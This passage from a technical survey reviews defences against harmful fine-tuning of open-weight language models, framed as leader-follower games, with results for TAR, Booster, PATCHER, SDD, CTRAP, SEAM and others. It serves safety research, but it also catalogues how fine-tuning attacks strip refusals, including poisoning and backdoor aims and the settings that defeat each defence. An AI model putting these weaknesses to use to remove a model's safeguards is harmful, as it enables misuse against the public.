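Here D_tr is the clean training data and D_p is the poison, which may be only a small fraction as large. The learner picks the weights w that best fit the combined data. The attacker chooses the poison beforehand so that these weights do badly on a separate validation set, D_v. So the attacker is on the outer level and predicts the learner's training, whereas in the problem Wen and colleagues pose, the provider is on the outer level and predicts the attacker's training.

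Lu and colleagues say that either order can be realistic, depending on whether the learner knows about the threat, and report that the order significantly affects the results.

The attacker also leads in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024), where the follower is a classifier trained on images that the attacker has subtly altered. The follower there need only come close to a best response, because neural network training usually stops at a solution that is good locally but perhaps not the best overall. In harmful fine-tuning, the provider leads and the attacker follows, but the attacker's training run is likewise only an approximate best response to the provider's model. A defence can therefore look strong merely because the attack was badly tuned.

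A fine-tuning service combines both games. Once the attacker has uploaded a dataset, the provider's machines fit the model to it, as the learner does in a poisoning game. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) accordingly uses one general formula for poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, with the attacker on the outer level. Its special case for harmful fine-tuning takes the original model as given. This is enough to describe an attack, but it leaves out the earlier step that makes the provider the leader, in which the provider chose the model with such attacks in mind.

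### Several kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in what they want, what they can spend and how capable a model they need. A Bayesian Stackelberg game represents these differences by giving the follower a private type. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026), the leader commits to a strategy, the follower's type is drawn from a probability distribution, and the follower plays the best response for that type. The leader chooses the commitment with the best average result over all the types. ARMOR, the police program at Los Angeles airport, handled several types of attacker this way.

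Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, worked out such a model for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model together by sending updates to a central server, while each keeps its own data. Some of the devices may be malicious. The server leads, and an attacker's type has three parts: the aim (ruining the model in general or planting a hidden trigger), the attack method and its settings. The equilibrium solves

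$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\big[J_D(\theta,\phi^{*}_{\xi},\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi^{*}_{\xi}\in\arg\max_{\phi}\ J_A(\theta,\phi,\xi)\ \text{ for every type } \xi$$

In this formula, θ is the server's defence policy, ξ is the attacker's type and φ is the attacker's policy. The two J's are the expected total rewards of the defender and the attacker, and Q is the defender's estimate of how common each type is. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that one could base Q on how often each known method has appeared in the past. For harmful fine-tuning, such a count would probably reflect what researchers publish more than what attackers do.

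They also criticise this equilibrium because the defender's policy stays fixed even as the attacker's behaviour gradually reveals its type. In their alternative, the meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a starting policy and a rule for adjusting it as evidence comes in, and each type of attacker responds to the adjusted policy. A fine-tuning service could do something similar because it sees what customers upload, but a provider can't adjust weights it has already published.

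Knowing what each type wants is a deeper difficulty. Bollini and colleagues note that earlier work on learning to play these games over many rounds assumed that the leader knows the payoffs of every possible type, which in security would mean knowing the preferences of every possible attacker. They drop this assumption and ask how much the leader loses compared with always making the best commitment. If the leader sees only what each follower did, the total loss can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs. If the leader also learns each follower's type afterwards, the total loss grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

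A fine-tuning service that catches a harmful upload can see what the attacker did, but finding out who sent it, for what purpose and on what budget is much harder. The worst case in the proof is artificial, and a real service might learn faster. Still, the result suggests that a record of blocked uploads is a poor substitute for knowing something about the attackers.

### The immunization conditions as limits on the provider

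The constraint in the two-level problem requires only that the model be useful before the attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) gives a longer list of conditions that a protected model must satisfy, called immunization conditions. The paper uses no game theory, but each condition can be read as a limit on the leader's choice.

Resistance means that harmful training fails, or at least takes a long time. Let f measure the harmfulness of the protected model M after t steps of harmful training, and let φ be the highest level that the provider will accept. Strong resistance requires

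$$f\big(M^{*}_{\theta[t]},\,D_{\text{harmful}}\big)\ \le\ \varphi\quad\text{for every number of steps } t$$

With weak resistance, the attacker can eventually get past φ, but the provider tries to maximise the number of steps this takes, ideally to more than the attacker's budget allows. This raises the cost c(a) in the attacker's payoff and leaves the eventual harm unchanged. BECON, the defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), provides weak resistance because it slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

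Rosati and colleagues suggest setting φ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A laxer standard would require only that the protected model end up less harmful than an unprotected one after the same attack, but they do not consider that a real defence. They also assume that the attacker lacks the resources to train a capable model from scratch, since resistance would be pointless against an attacker who could.

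Stability means that the protected model does about as well on harmless tasks as the unprotected one. It corresponds to Wen and colleagues' usefulness constraint. Without this requirement, a provider could solve the problem by publishing a useless model.

Generalisation means that resistance also holds against harmful data the provider did not use to build the defence. In the easier version, the attacker uses new examples of the same kind of harm. The harder version involves a different kind of harm, so the provider might prepare the model with toxic text and the attacker might then train it to answer dangerous questions. This condition limits what the provider may know when it moves.

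Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks in about the same number of steps as before. This condition adds a second follower to the game, the honest customer, whose results the provider wants to protect. Rosati and colleagues treat it as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning, but they warn that people with innocent purposes would want to undo such a defence. Li, Wang and colleagues make harmless adaptation one of their three requirements, as a company that sells fine-tuning would almost have to.

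The conditions conflict with each other. BECON was tested for resistance, general usefulness and trainability, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports a clear trade-off between stronger resistance and overall performance.

### Three defences, three winners

The choice of payoff can decide which defence looks best. Suppose a provider has three candidate defences that cost the same and leave the model equally useful before an attack. The provider considers three attacks: a benchmark's standard attack, the same attack with longer training, and the same attack with other harmful data. The entries are invented attack success rates in percent.

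| Defence | Benchmark attack | Longer training | Other data | Worst case | Worst case above the capability floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| C | 10 | 70 (capability below the floor) | 15 | 70 | 15 |

Defence A does best on the benchmark, where only 5% of harmful requests succeed. But an attacker who knows about A will train for longer and raise that rate to 60%. A provider that expects the attacker's best response and ignores capability should choose B, under which at most 35% succeed.

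With the capability floor, C does better than the alternatives. Longer training gets C to answer 70% of harmful requests, but it damages the model too much for the attacker to use. The best attack that leaves the model usable is the one with other data, which gets C to answer only 15% of harmful requests.

A Bayesian provider might believe that each attacker can carry out only one of these attacks. If 80% of attackers use the benchmark attack and 10% use each of the others, the average success rate is 14% for A and 22.5% for B. If all three attacks are equally common, it is 35% for A and about 28% for B, so B now has the lower rate. C averages 16.5% in the first case and about 32% in the second, or 9.5% and about 8% if answers from the damaged model count as harmless.

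C would fall behind B if an attacker found a gentler training run that reached 50% and kept the model above the floor. C's advantage also depends on treating the floor as a strict limit. Suppose instead that the payoff formula's gradual penalty applies, longer training leaves C 10 points below the floor, and all the attacks cost the same. Longer training is then worth 70 − 10λ to the attacker, compared with 15 for other data, so the attacker will still choose longer training unless λ is at least 5.5.

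## Can a model be trained against the attack it will face?

A provider could compare three finished defences by attacking each one. In practice it has to search all possible settings of billions of weights, which it can only do by training. Each update should change the weights so that the model does better after an attack. Nobody can compute that update exactly for a large model, so the methods below approximate it. They differ mainly in how much of the attack they simulate.

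### Why the exact problem is out of reach

Suppose the attacker uses gradient descent, the simplest form of training. It starts from the published weights θ and repeatedly takes a small step that makes the harmful answers in its data more probable:

$$z_0=\theta,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\nabla L_-(z_t)$$

L₋ is the loss on the harmful examples, ∇L₋ is its gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest), η is the learning rate and zₜ is the model after t steps. The provider wants the model to keep refusing after T steps, so it looks for the θ that makes L₊, the ordinary training loss on refusals, lowest after the attack. The provider uses L₊ because it can't train on the attack success rate. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of harmful answers unchanged, which gives no direction to move in.

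In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Wen and colleagues derive the gradient that the provider would need:

$$\nabla_\theta L_+(z_T(\theta))=\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta\,\nabla^2L_-(z_t)\big)\Big]\,\nabla L_+(z_T)$$

The last factor gives the direction in which to change the attacked weights to make refusals more probable. The product in brackets converts this direction into a change in the original weights, with one factor for each step of the attack. I is the identity matrix, and ∇²L₋ is a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it has 64 quintillion entries.

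Software can multiply by this matrix without writing it out, but it has to store or recompute every intermediate model along the attack. One copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes, so storing every model from a 1,000-step attack would take about 16 terabytes. The provider would have to repeat the calculation for each of its own training updates.

This covers only one attack, but the attacker can choose among many. In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026) write the inner problem as a maximum over all fine-tuning strategies. They call solving it directly intractable, because each of the provider's updates would require a full search for the best attack.

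An invented example with a single weight shows the product's effect. Suppose the harmful loss is a bowl with its lowest point at h, and each attack step closes 1% of the remaining distance to h. Moving the starting weight by 1 then moves the attacked weight by 0.90 after ten steps, by 0.05 after 300, and by almost nothing after 2,000. In this example, the provider's choice of starting weight has almost no effect on the result of a long enough attack.

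Real language models have much more complicated losses, and a defence depends on this complexity. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as a region where useful tasks are still easy to learn but training on the harmful task leads to a poor local optimum. They concede that an attacker could escape by resetting parts of the network, though this would lose some of the expensive pre-training.

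### Two shortcuts

The first shortcut is truncation. The provider simulates only K steps of an attack that may last thousands, and hopes that resistance to the short attack carries over to the long one.

The other is the first-order approximation, which leaves out the product of matrices. The provider works out which change would help the attacked model and applies the same change to the original:

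$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\eta\,\nabla L_+(z_K(\theta))$$

In the one-weight example, this gives a gradient that points in the right direction but is too large, by a factor of about 20 after 300 steps. With many weights, the direction can also be wrong, because the true product shrinks some directions much more than others.

The attacked model is θ + δ(θ), where δ is the attacker's change to the weights. The approximation leaves out the product, which amounts to treating δ as fixed, so at each update the provider ignores its own influence on the attacker's reply. In the earlier game with two actions each, a leader who reasoned this way would get 2 instead of the 3.5 available through commitment. Recomputing the attack as the model changes makes up for some of this, but probably not all.

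### Several simulated steps: MLAC and TAR

Henderson and colleagues proposed the earliest of these methods, meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. They measure success by comparing the protected model with a network whose weights are random:

$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

Here f is a fine-tuning procedure that the attacker has the resources to run, D is a harmful dataset with n examples, M is performance on the harmful task, and θʳ is the random weights. The first maximum is the attacker's best response, though the paper doesn't use that term. If the difference is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing by starting from the protected model.

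In each MLAC update, a simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. The provider measures the harmful loss after every step, then changes the original weights to raise the average of these losses while keeping the loss on a useful task low. The same procedure also trains the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer to make the attack work better.

On a yes-or-no task, a model can reach a very high loss by always giving the wrong answer, but an attacker would only have to reverse its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore also let the simulated attacker rescale the model's outputs in the best possible way before they compute the loss.

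The MLAC experiments used BERT-tiny, a language model with only a few million weights, and short professional biographies. The useful task was identifying the person's profession, and the harmful task was inferring their gender. All pronouns were replaced with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialised network could learn the harmful task from ten examples. The test attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps. With 16 simulated steps, the protected model was hardly more useful to this attacker than a randomly initialised network, but the defence had no effect without simulated steps.

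So the resistance also held against attacks about 60 times as long as the simulated ones. This is encouraging, but the experiment used a tiny model and only one pair of tasks, and the attacker's data resembled the provider's.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with about a thousand times as many weights. Their method, TAR, first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as training that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous topics. It then trains the model to keep that safeguard under attack:

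$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the safeguard's average loss over a set of simulated attacks, and the second preserves the model's other abilities. The two λ's set their relative weight. Because the first term is an average, TAR trains the model against a mixture of attackers, as in a Bayesian game, rather than the worst one.

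TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps each and uses the first-order approximation. It also treats the model at every fourth step as the result of a shorter attack, so each run provides several attacks.

The choice of loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered quickly. The spike met the training objective on average but produced little resistance. For hazardous knowledge, they therefore maximised entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, at points throughout the attack. The attacker's loss then stayed high for the whole simulated run.

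They tested the result with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They ran 24 to 26 attacks per topic, each lasting 500 steps by default. In the table, the hazardous scores for TAR are averages after these attacks, and the general scores were measured before any attack. All scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 25%.

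| Topic | Hazardous, no defence | Hazardous, TAR | General, no defence | General, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The protection lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a provider that wants people to use its model. TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any attack, TAR had already lowered the score for conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

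Longer simulated attacks helped. As Tamirisa and colleagues increased K from 8 to 64, the real attacker's loss stayed high for longer.

The choice of simulated attacks also mattered. Earlier versions of TAR had failed against an attack that differed in the order of its data. Adding a 64-step version of this attack to training cut accuracy on the biology questions from 58.7% to 29.7% after two 500-step attacks of the same kind. Average accuracy over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. A provider can therefore repair a weakness it knows about. TAR still protected unevenly against low-rank methods such as LoRA, and against some learning rates not used in training.

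Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected part of their evaluation. A software bug had caused the test attacks to present their data in orders that also occurred during TAR's training. With the bug fixed, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000. Other researchers overturned more of the original conclusions by changing the attack.

### Cheaper attackers: Booster and AntiDote

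Booster, from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulates a single step. If θ′ denotes the weights after one small harmful step from θ, the provider minimises

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\big[L_-(\theta)-L_-(\theta')\big]$$

The first term is ordinary safety training. The bracketed expression measures how much the harmful step lowers the harmful loss, so Booster trains the model toward weights from which the attacker's first step lowers that loss only slightly. The formula does not account for any later steps.

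Huang and colleagues report that Booster makes models less harmful after fine-tuning while preserving their performance on customers' tasks. They designed it for fine-tuning services, where the provider can limit how far the weights move.

Simulating one step isn't necessarily fast, because Booster repeats the simulation for every update. When Wen and colleagues trained several defences on the same small model, plain safety training took 1 hour, TAR took 2.5 hours and Booster took 3.3 hours.

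In AntiDote, Sanyal and colleagues use a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the attack directly instead of simulating a training run. The hypernetwork takes the model's internal activations on a harmful request and outputs a set of LoRA matrices, the small additions to the weights that an attacker might otherwise obtain by fine-tuning. One pass through this network takes much less compute than training, and the provider can compute gradients through it exactly.

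The two networks train in turns. While the model stays fixed, the hypernetwork learns to produce additions that make the model prefer harmful answers to safe ones. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed and the model learns to prefer the safe answers even with the harmful additions in place. In this second phase, AntiDote also separately trains the model on ordinary tasks without the additions, so that resisting attacks does not interfere with learning to be useful.

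Sanyal and colleagues describe this as a game between a defender and an adversary. Training the two in turn is usually a way to look for a Nash equilibrium, but AntiDote seems to keep some of the leader's foresight, because the attack its hypernetwork generates depends on the model's activations. When the model changes, the attack changes too, even while the hypernetwork stays fixed.

In tests on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, AntiDote was reportedly up to 27.4% more robust than competing defences, with less than 0.5% loss of capability. These are best-case figures. The 52 attacks in the tests also included cleverly worded prompts, so the robustness figure doesn't measure resistance to fine-tuning alone. AntiDote's gradients are exact only for an attacker who behaves like the hypernetwork. An attacker who updates every weight over thousands of steps can reach models that no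 LoRA addition produces.

### PATCHER: a long attack, used many times

Wen and colleagues wanted to simulate much longer attacks, with updates to every weight, without paying for a new one at each step of the defence. Their method, PATCHER, runs one long attack, records how it changed the weights, and reuses that change many times. The loop has four stages:

1. Copy the current model and train the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
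2. Subtract the current weights from the copy's weights. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
3. Go back to the current model and train it on refusals for 1,000 steps, while keeping δ fixed.
4. Start again from the resulting model.

During the third stage, PATCHER minimises

$$\alpha\,L_+(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_+(\theta)$$

The first part trains the model to refuse with the attack vector added to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse without the vector. In the main experiments, α is one half. A higher α gave more resistance, but at α = 1 training became unstable and the model could become incoherent.

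PATCHER goes through the loop 15 times, which takes 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps. Running a fresh 300-step attack for every defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps. Training took 2.25 hours, or 1.55 hours when the attack and the defence ran at the same time on separate processors.

The theory behind PATCHER concerns the error in the gradient. Let ĝ be the gradient that the provider actually uses. Its relative error is

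$$\sigma(\theta)=\frac{\big\|\hat g-\nabla_\theta L_+(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))\big\|}{\big\|\nabla_\theta L_+(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))\big\|}$$

An error below 1 guarantees that a small enough update helps. Wen and colleagues prove that, when the simulated attack is no longer than the real one and the learning rate is small,

$$\sigma(\theta)\ \le\ \eta\,\big[M_-\,T_{\text{test}}+M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big]+O(\eta^2)$$

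T_test is the length of the real attack, and T_train is the length of the simulated one. M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful loss and the refusal loss, respectively, change as the weights move. G limits the size of the harmful-loss gradient relative to the refusal-loss gradient. O(η²) stands for terms that become negligible as the learning rate η shrinks.

The part with the difference in lengths comes from truncation, and it disappears when the simulation is as long as the real attack. The part before it comes from the first-order approximation. It grows with the length of the real attack, and more simulation does not reduce it.

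A second result is that keeping the same attack vector for k defence steps adds about η²M₋M₊Tk to the bound, where T is now the length of both attacks. Because the learning rate η is squared, this term is small unless k is very large. In the experiments, keeping an attack vector for 200, 500 or 1,000 steps led to attack success rates of 8.8%, 11.0% and 18.2% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Moderate reuse weakened the defence only slightly, but 1,000 steps, the setting used in the main experiments, weakened it noticeably more.

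The theory makes the strong assumption that the simulated and real attacks use the same data, the same learning rate and plain gradient descent. The experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate training algorithm, and the real attacker's data can be quite different. The bound also matches only part of the results. Against a 2,000-step attack, lengthening the simulation from 50 to 300 steps closes only 13% of the gap in length, but it produced most of the improvement, and longer simulations added less. Wen and colleagues suggest that simulated and real attacks diverge because their data differ.

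### PATCHER's results

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The attacker fine-tuned all of the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset, mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. Wen and colleagues repeated each main experiment with five random seeds. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only those graded 5 counted as harmful.

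PATCHER's simulated attacks had also used examples from BeaverTails, but different ones. Two further tests used harmful data from other datasets. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench in percent.

| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
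| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER had a large advantage when the attacker's data came from the same source as its own. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO instead, 71.4% of harmful requests succeeded, only slightly less than the 76.1% for plain safety training. So PATCHER lost most of its protection on this benchmark when the attacker used different data. Rosati and colleagues' generalisation condition is meant to rule out this failure. PATCHER's gains against the same attack were somewhat larger on two other sets of harmful requests.

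Protection was also weaker on a larger model and when the attacker's dataset was larger. On Llama3-8B with BeaverTails data, the attack success rate was 56.4% with PATCHER and 90.7% with plain safety training.

Wen and colleagues ran the competing defences themselves and may have tuned them less well than their developers, who usually know their own method best, though they did search for good settings for Vaccine and Booster. TAR's result is harder to interpret because it did far worse than plain safety training on the small model. On Llama3-8B, they lacked the memory to run TAR's training, so they tested the version its developers had released, which beat plain safety training on two of the three benchmarks. This suggests that TAR's poor result on the small model came at least partly from its transfer to a new model.

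Five models graded the same experiment, and the size of PATCHER's lead depends heavily on which one is the judge. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Qwen3-Max rated 51.1% of answers harmful with plain safety training and 20.9% with PATCHER, a difference of 30 points.

| Judge | Plain safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 16.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 15.7 |
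| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 10.2 |

PATCHER still comes first with every judge, but its lead over plain safety training shrinks to between 3 and 6 points. Qwen3-Max was fairly accurate when compared with a student's labels. On AdvBench, it flagged 54 answers, including 42 of the 51 that the student had labelled harmful. That is some reason to trust it, but it doesn't explain why the other judges flagged so much less harm in the undefended model's answers.

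PATCHER did not make the model less useful. After fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful data and ordinary instructions, the model trained with PATCHER scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for the model given plain safety training.

Booster did worse on the trainability condition. When Wen and colleagues used LoRA at the default learning rate on the mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems, the Booster model solved only 8.0% of test problems with small LoRA matrices and 4.3% with larger ones. The plain model solved 16.0% with either size. They suggest that a model trained to be insensitive to small weight changes may also learn little from an honest customer's low-rank updates.

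### When the attacker changes the settings

An appendix tests PATCHER against attackers who alter the training recipe. These results are averages over the three benchmarks, as judged by Qwen3-Max.

| Change to the attack | Plain safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Learning rate doubled | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| Learning rate ten times as high | 70.2 | 59.1 |
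| Different training algorithm (RMSProp) | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| All harmful data at the end | 44.5 | 30.8 |

An attacker who could choose from this list would pick the fivefold learning rate, which triples the attack success rate against PATCHER to 64.4%. The same choice is best against plain safety training, so PATCHER reduces the worst case in the table from 79.9% to 64.4%, a much smaller benefit than under the default attack. These figures include attacked models regardless of how capable they remained, so some may be less useful than others.

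In three other settings PATCHER did worse than plain safety training. One used LoRA at the default learning rate (10.3% against 8.9%), and the other two used different training objectives (42.1% against 40.7%, and 28.1% against 21.3%). The appendix doesn't report the spread across seeds for these tests, so the two small differences could be noise.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge the weakness at moderately high learning rates and propose simulating attackers with a wider range of learning rates, algorithms and objectives. TAR already trains against several kinds of attack, and its results suggest that this would help against the kinds included. But the attacker in Wen and colleagues' tests tried a list of changes, mostly one at a time, whereas a real attacker could combine them.

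### Four assumptions about the attacker

Some defences do not simulate an attack. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen defences and sorts them by how their training loss accounts for the future attacker. It states that the defender commits before release and the attacker then chooses how long to train, but it does not call this a Stackelberg game. It finds four templates, each of which adds something to L_align, an ordinary loss for safety and usefulness.

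In the bounded-perturbation template, the provider trains the model to stay safe under any small disturbance δ from a set Δ:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$$

The last term is the loss on ordinary tasks. Vaccine fits this formulation. It disturbs the model's internal activations while training on refusals, so that the refusals survive such disturbances. The provider assumes that the attacker's training will have no larger effect than the disturbances in Δ.

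The information-removal template tries to leave the attacker with nothing to recover:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_-(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$$

The second term raises the harmful loss, and the third removes useful structure from the model's activations on harmful content. RepNoise does this by pushing those activations towards random noise. RepNoise can remove only the structure that exists when the provider trains the defence, and an attacker with enough data and time may be able to teach the model the same things again.

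Look-ahead defences simulate the attack and put a condition on its result:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

MLAC, TAR and Booster all have this form. So does PATCHER, which is not among the fifteen defences, although once δ is fixed its training resembles that of a bounded-perturbation defence with a single disturbance in the set. All four rely on the assumption that the real attack will resemble the simulated one in length, data and settings. The simulated attack ranges from one step in Booster to 300 in PATCHER, so the form alone is little indication of how strong a defence is.

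Some methods fit more than one template. Zloczower and colleagues place Antibody among the look-ahead defences because it trains the model to give a standard refusal after a simulated harmful step, but it also has a bounded-perturbation term. (The full method also gives customers' examples different weights during fine-tuning, which only a fine-tuning service can do.) They list AntiDote under bounded perturbation in their table but discuss it under look-ahead in the text. Both placements make sense, since its hypernetwork simulates an attack but can only produce low-rank changes.

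The coupling template uses no simulated attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+L_{\text{couple}}(\theta;\,D_h,\,D_c)$$

Here D_h is harmful data and D_c is ordinary data. The added term makes training that improves the model at harmful tasks also make it worse at everything else. The defence lets the attacker remove the refusals but tries to push the resulting model below the capability floor. It relies on the attacker being unable to improve the model at harmful tasks without also making it worse at everything else.

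## Can a provider make a successful attack useless?

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a provider can defeat an attack by preventing either one. Zloczower and colleagues divide defences on this basis. Anchoring defences, such as TAR and Booster, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let it learn that behaviour but try to make the same training ruin its general ability, which reduces the attacker's gain. A provider can also reduce that gain before safety training by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

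### SDD: good answers to the wrong question

The simplest self-destruction method is SDD, or Self-Degraded Defense. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. A request for help with a killing, for example, might be paired with instructions for making coffee. They used a text-similarity model to replace any answer that was relevant to the request, then fine-tuned the language model on the pairs in the ordinary way.

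Harmful fine-tuning makes the attacker's answers more probable and therefore the model's previous answers to the same requests less probable. In most safety-trained models, those previous answers are refusals, which the attacker wants to remove. With SDD, they are fluent and informative, and Chen and colleagues expect that making them less probable will damage the model's general ability to write fluent, informative answers.

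The weak step is the one from harmful requests to all requests. A model might simply learn to stop changing the subject when someone asks for something harmful, and go on answering everything else well. Chen and colleagues prove only that general ability falls under some settings of a highly simplified model, so the case for SDD rests on experiments. These are their capability scores for Llama2-7b-chat, in percent:

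| Model | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4 | 33.4 |
| With SDD | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| With SDD, after ordinary fine-tuning | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| With SDD, after harmful fine-tuning | 29.3 | 13.8 |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the attacked model had lost most of its knowledge. Its harmfulness rate was 0% after training on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. Chen and colleagues report rates of 50% to 80% for the undefended model, which match those Qi and colleagues published in 2023 and were probably reused. SDD was less effective on the version of Llama2-7b without safety training, where the harmfulness rate reached 21.2%, compared with 56.7% for the undefended model.

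The capability results don't include an undefended model given the same harmful training, so some of the drop may come from the attack itself. SDD also makes the released model give irrelevant answers where people would expect a refusal. A variant that refuses before giving the irrelevant answer protected about as well.

### CTRAP: collapse after one harmful step

CTRAP, the "collapse trap", uses the same one-step look-ahead as Booster but trains for a different result. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, minimise

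$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_-(\theta)\big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the model after one simulated harmful step of size α. The collapse loss is low when that model predicts the same fixed word, "error", after any text. Training therefore aims to produce a model that behaves well now but would start repeating "error" if someone fine-tuned it on harmful data. In Yi and colleagues' example, the attacked model begins its answer with three ordinary words and then repeats "error" to the end.

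CTRAP was designed for fine-tuning services and tested with up to 500 harmful examples. At 500, a moderation model flagged 65.5% of the answers from an undefended Gemma2-9B, 58.0% with the best competing defence, and 11.3% with CTRAP. On average across three models and both wholly and partly harmful uploads, CTRAP cut the flagged share from 25.1% to 4.0%.

The method is sensitive to the size of the simulated step. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful share was 2.2% at the default size, 12.2% at a tenth of that size and 10.8% at five times that size. The evidence for the collapse is also hard to interpret. The collapse loss is defined so that it should fall as the model collapses, but Yi and colleagues describe it as rising when the trap works, so their plot may show some other quantity.

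### SEAM: opposing gradients

SEAM puts the conflict between harm and usefulness directly into the training loss. Let g₋ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_c the gradient of the loss on ordinary data. An attacker's small step against g₋ changes the ordinary loss by approximately

$$L_c(\theta-\eta g_-)-L_c(\theta)\ \approx\ -\eta\; g_-\cdot g_c$$

The product on the right is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and harmful training then also makes the model better at ordinary tasks. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and every harmful step makes the model worse at those tasks. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore adds the cosine similarity of the gradients, which ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), to the loss that training minimizes. A second term raises the harmful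 loss, so that an attack needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way, and a third trains the model to refuse.

Lowering the similarity exactly would require the enormous matrix of second derivatives. SEAM only needs that matrix multiplied by particular vectors, and the method estimates each product from two ordinary gradients:

$$\nabla^2L(\theta)\,v\ \approx\ \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

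The error shrinks with ε until rounding errors take over. Training took slightly longer than TAR.

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates and repeated each attack 20 times. In the table, harmfulness is the average classifier score, and capability is the average score on four benchmarks. The undamaged model's capability score is 51.6.

| Learning rate (lowest = 1) | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
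|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

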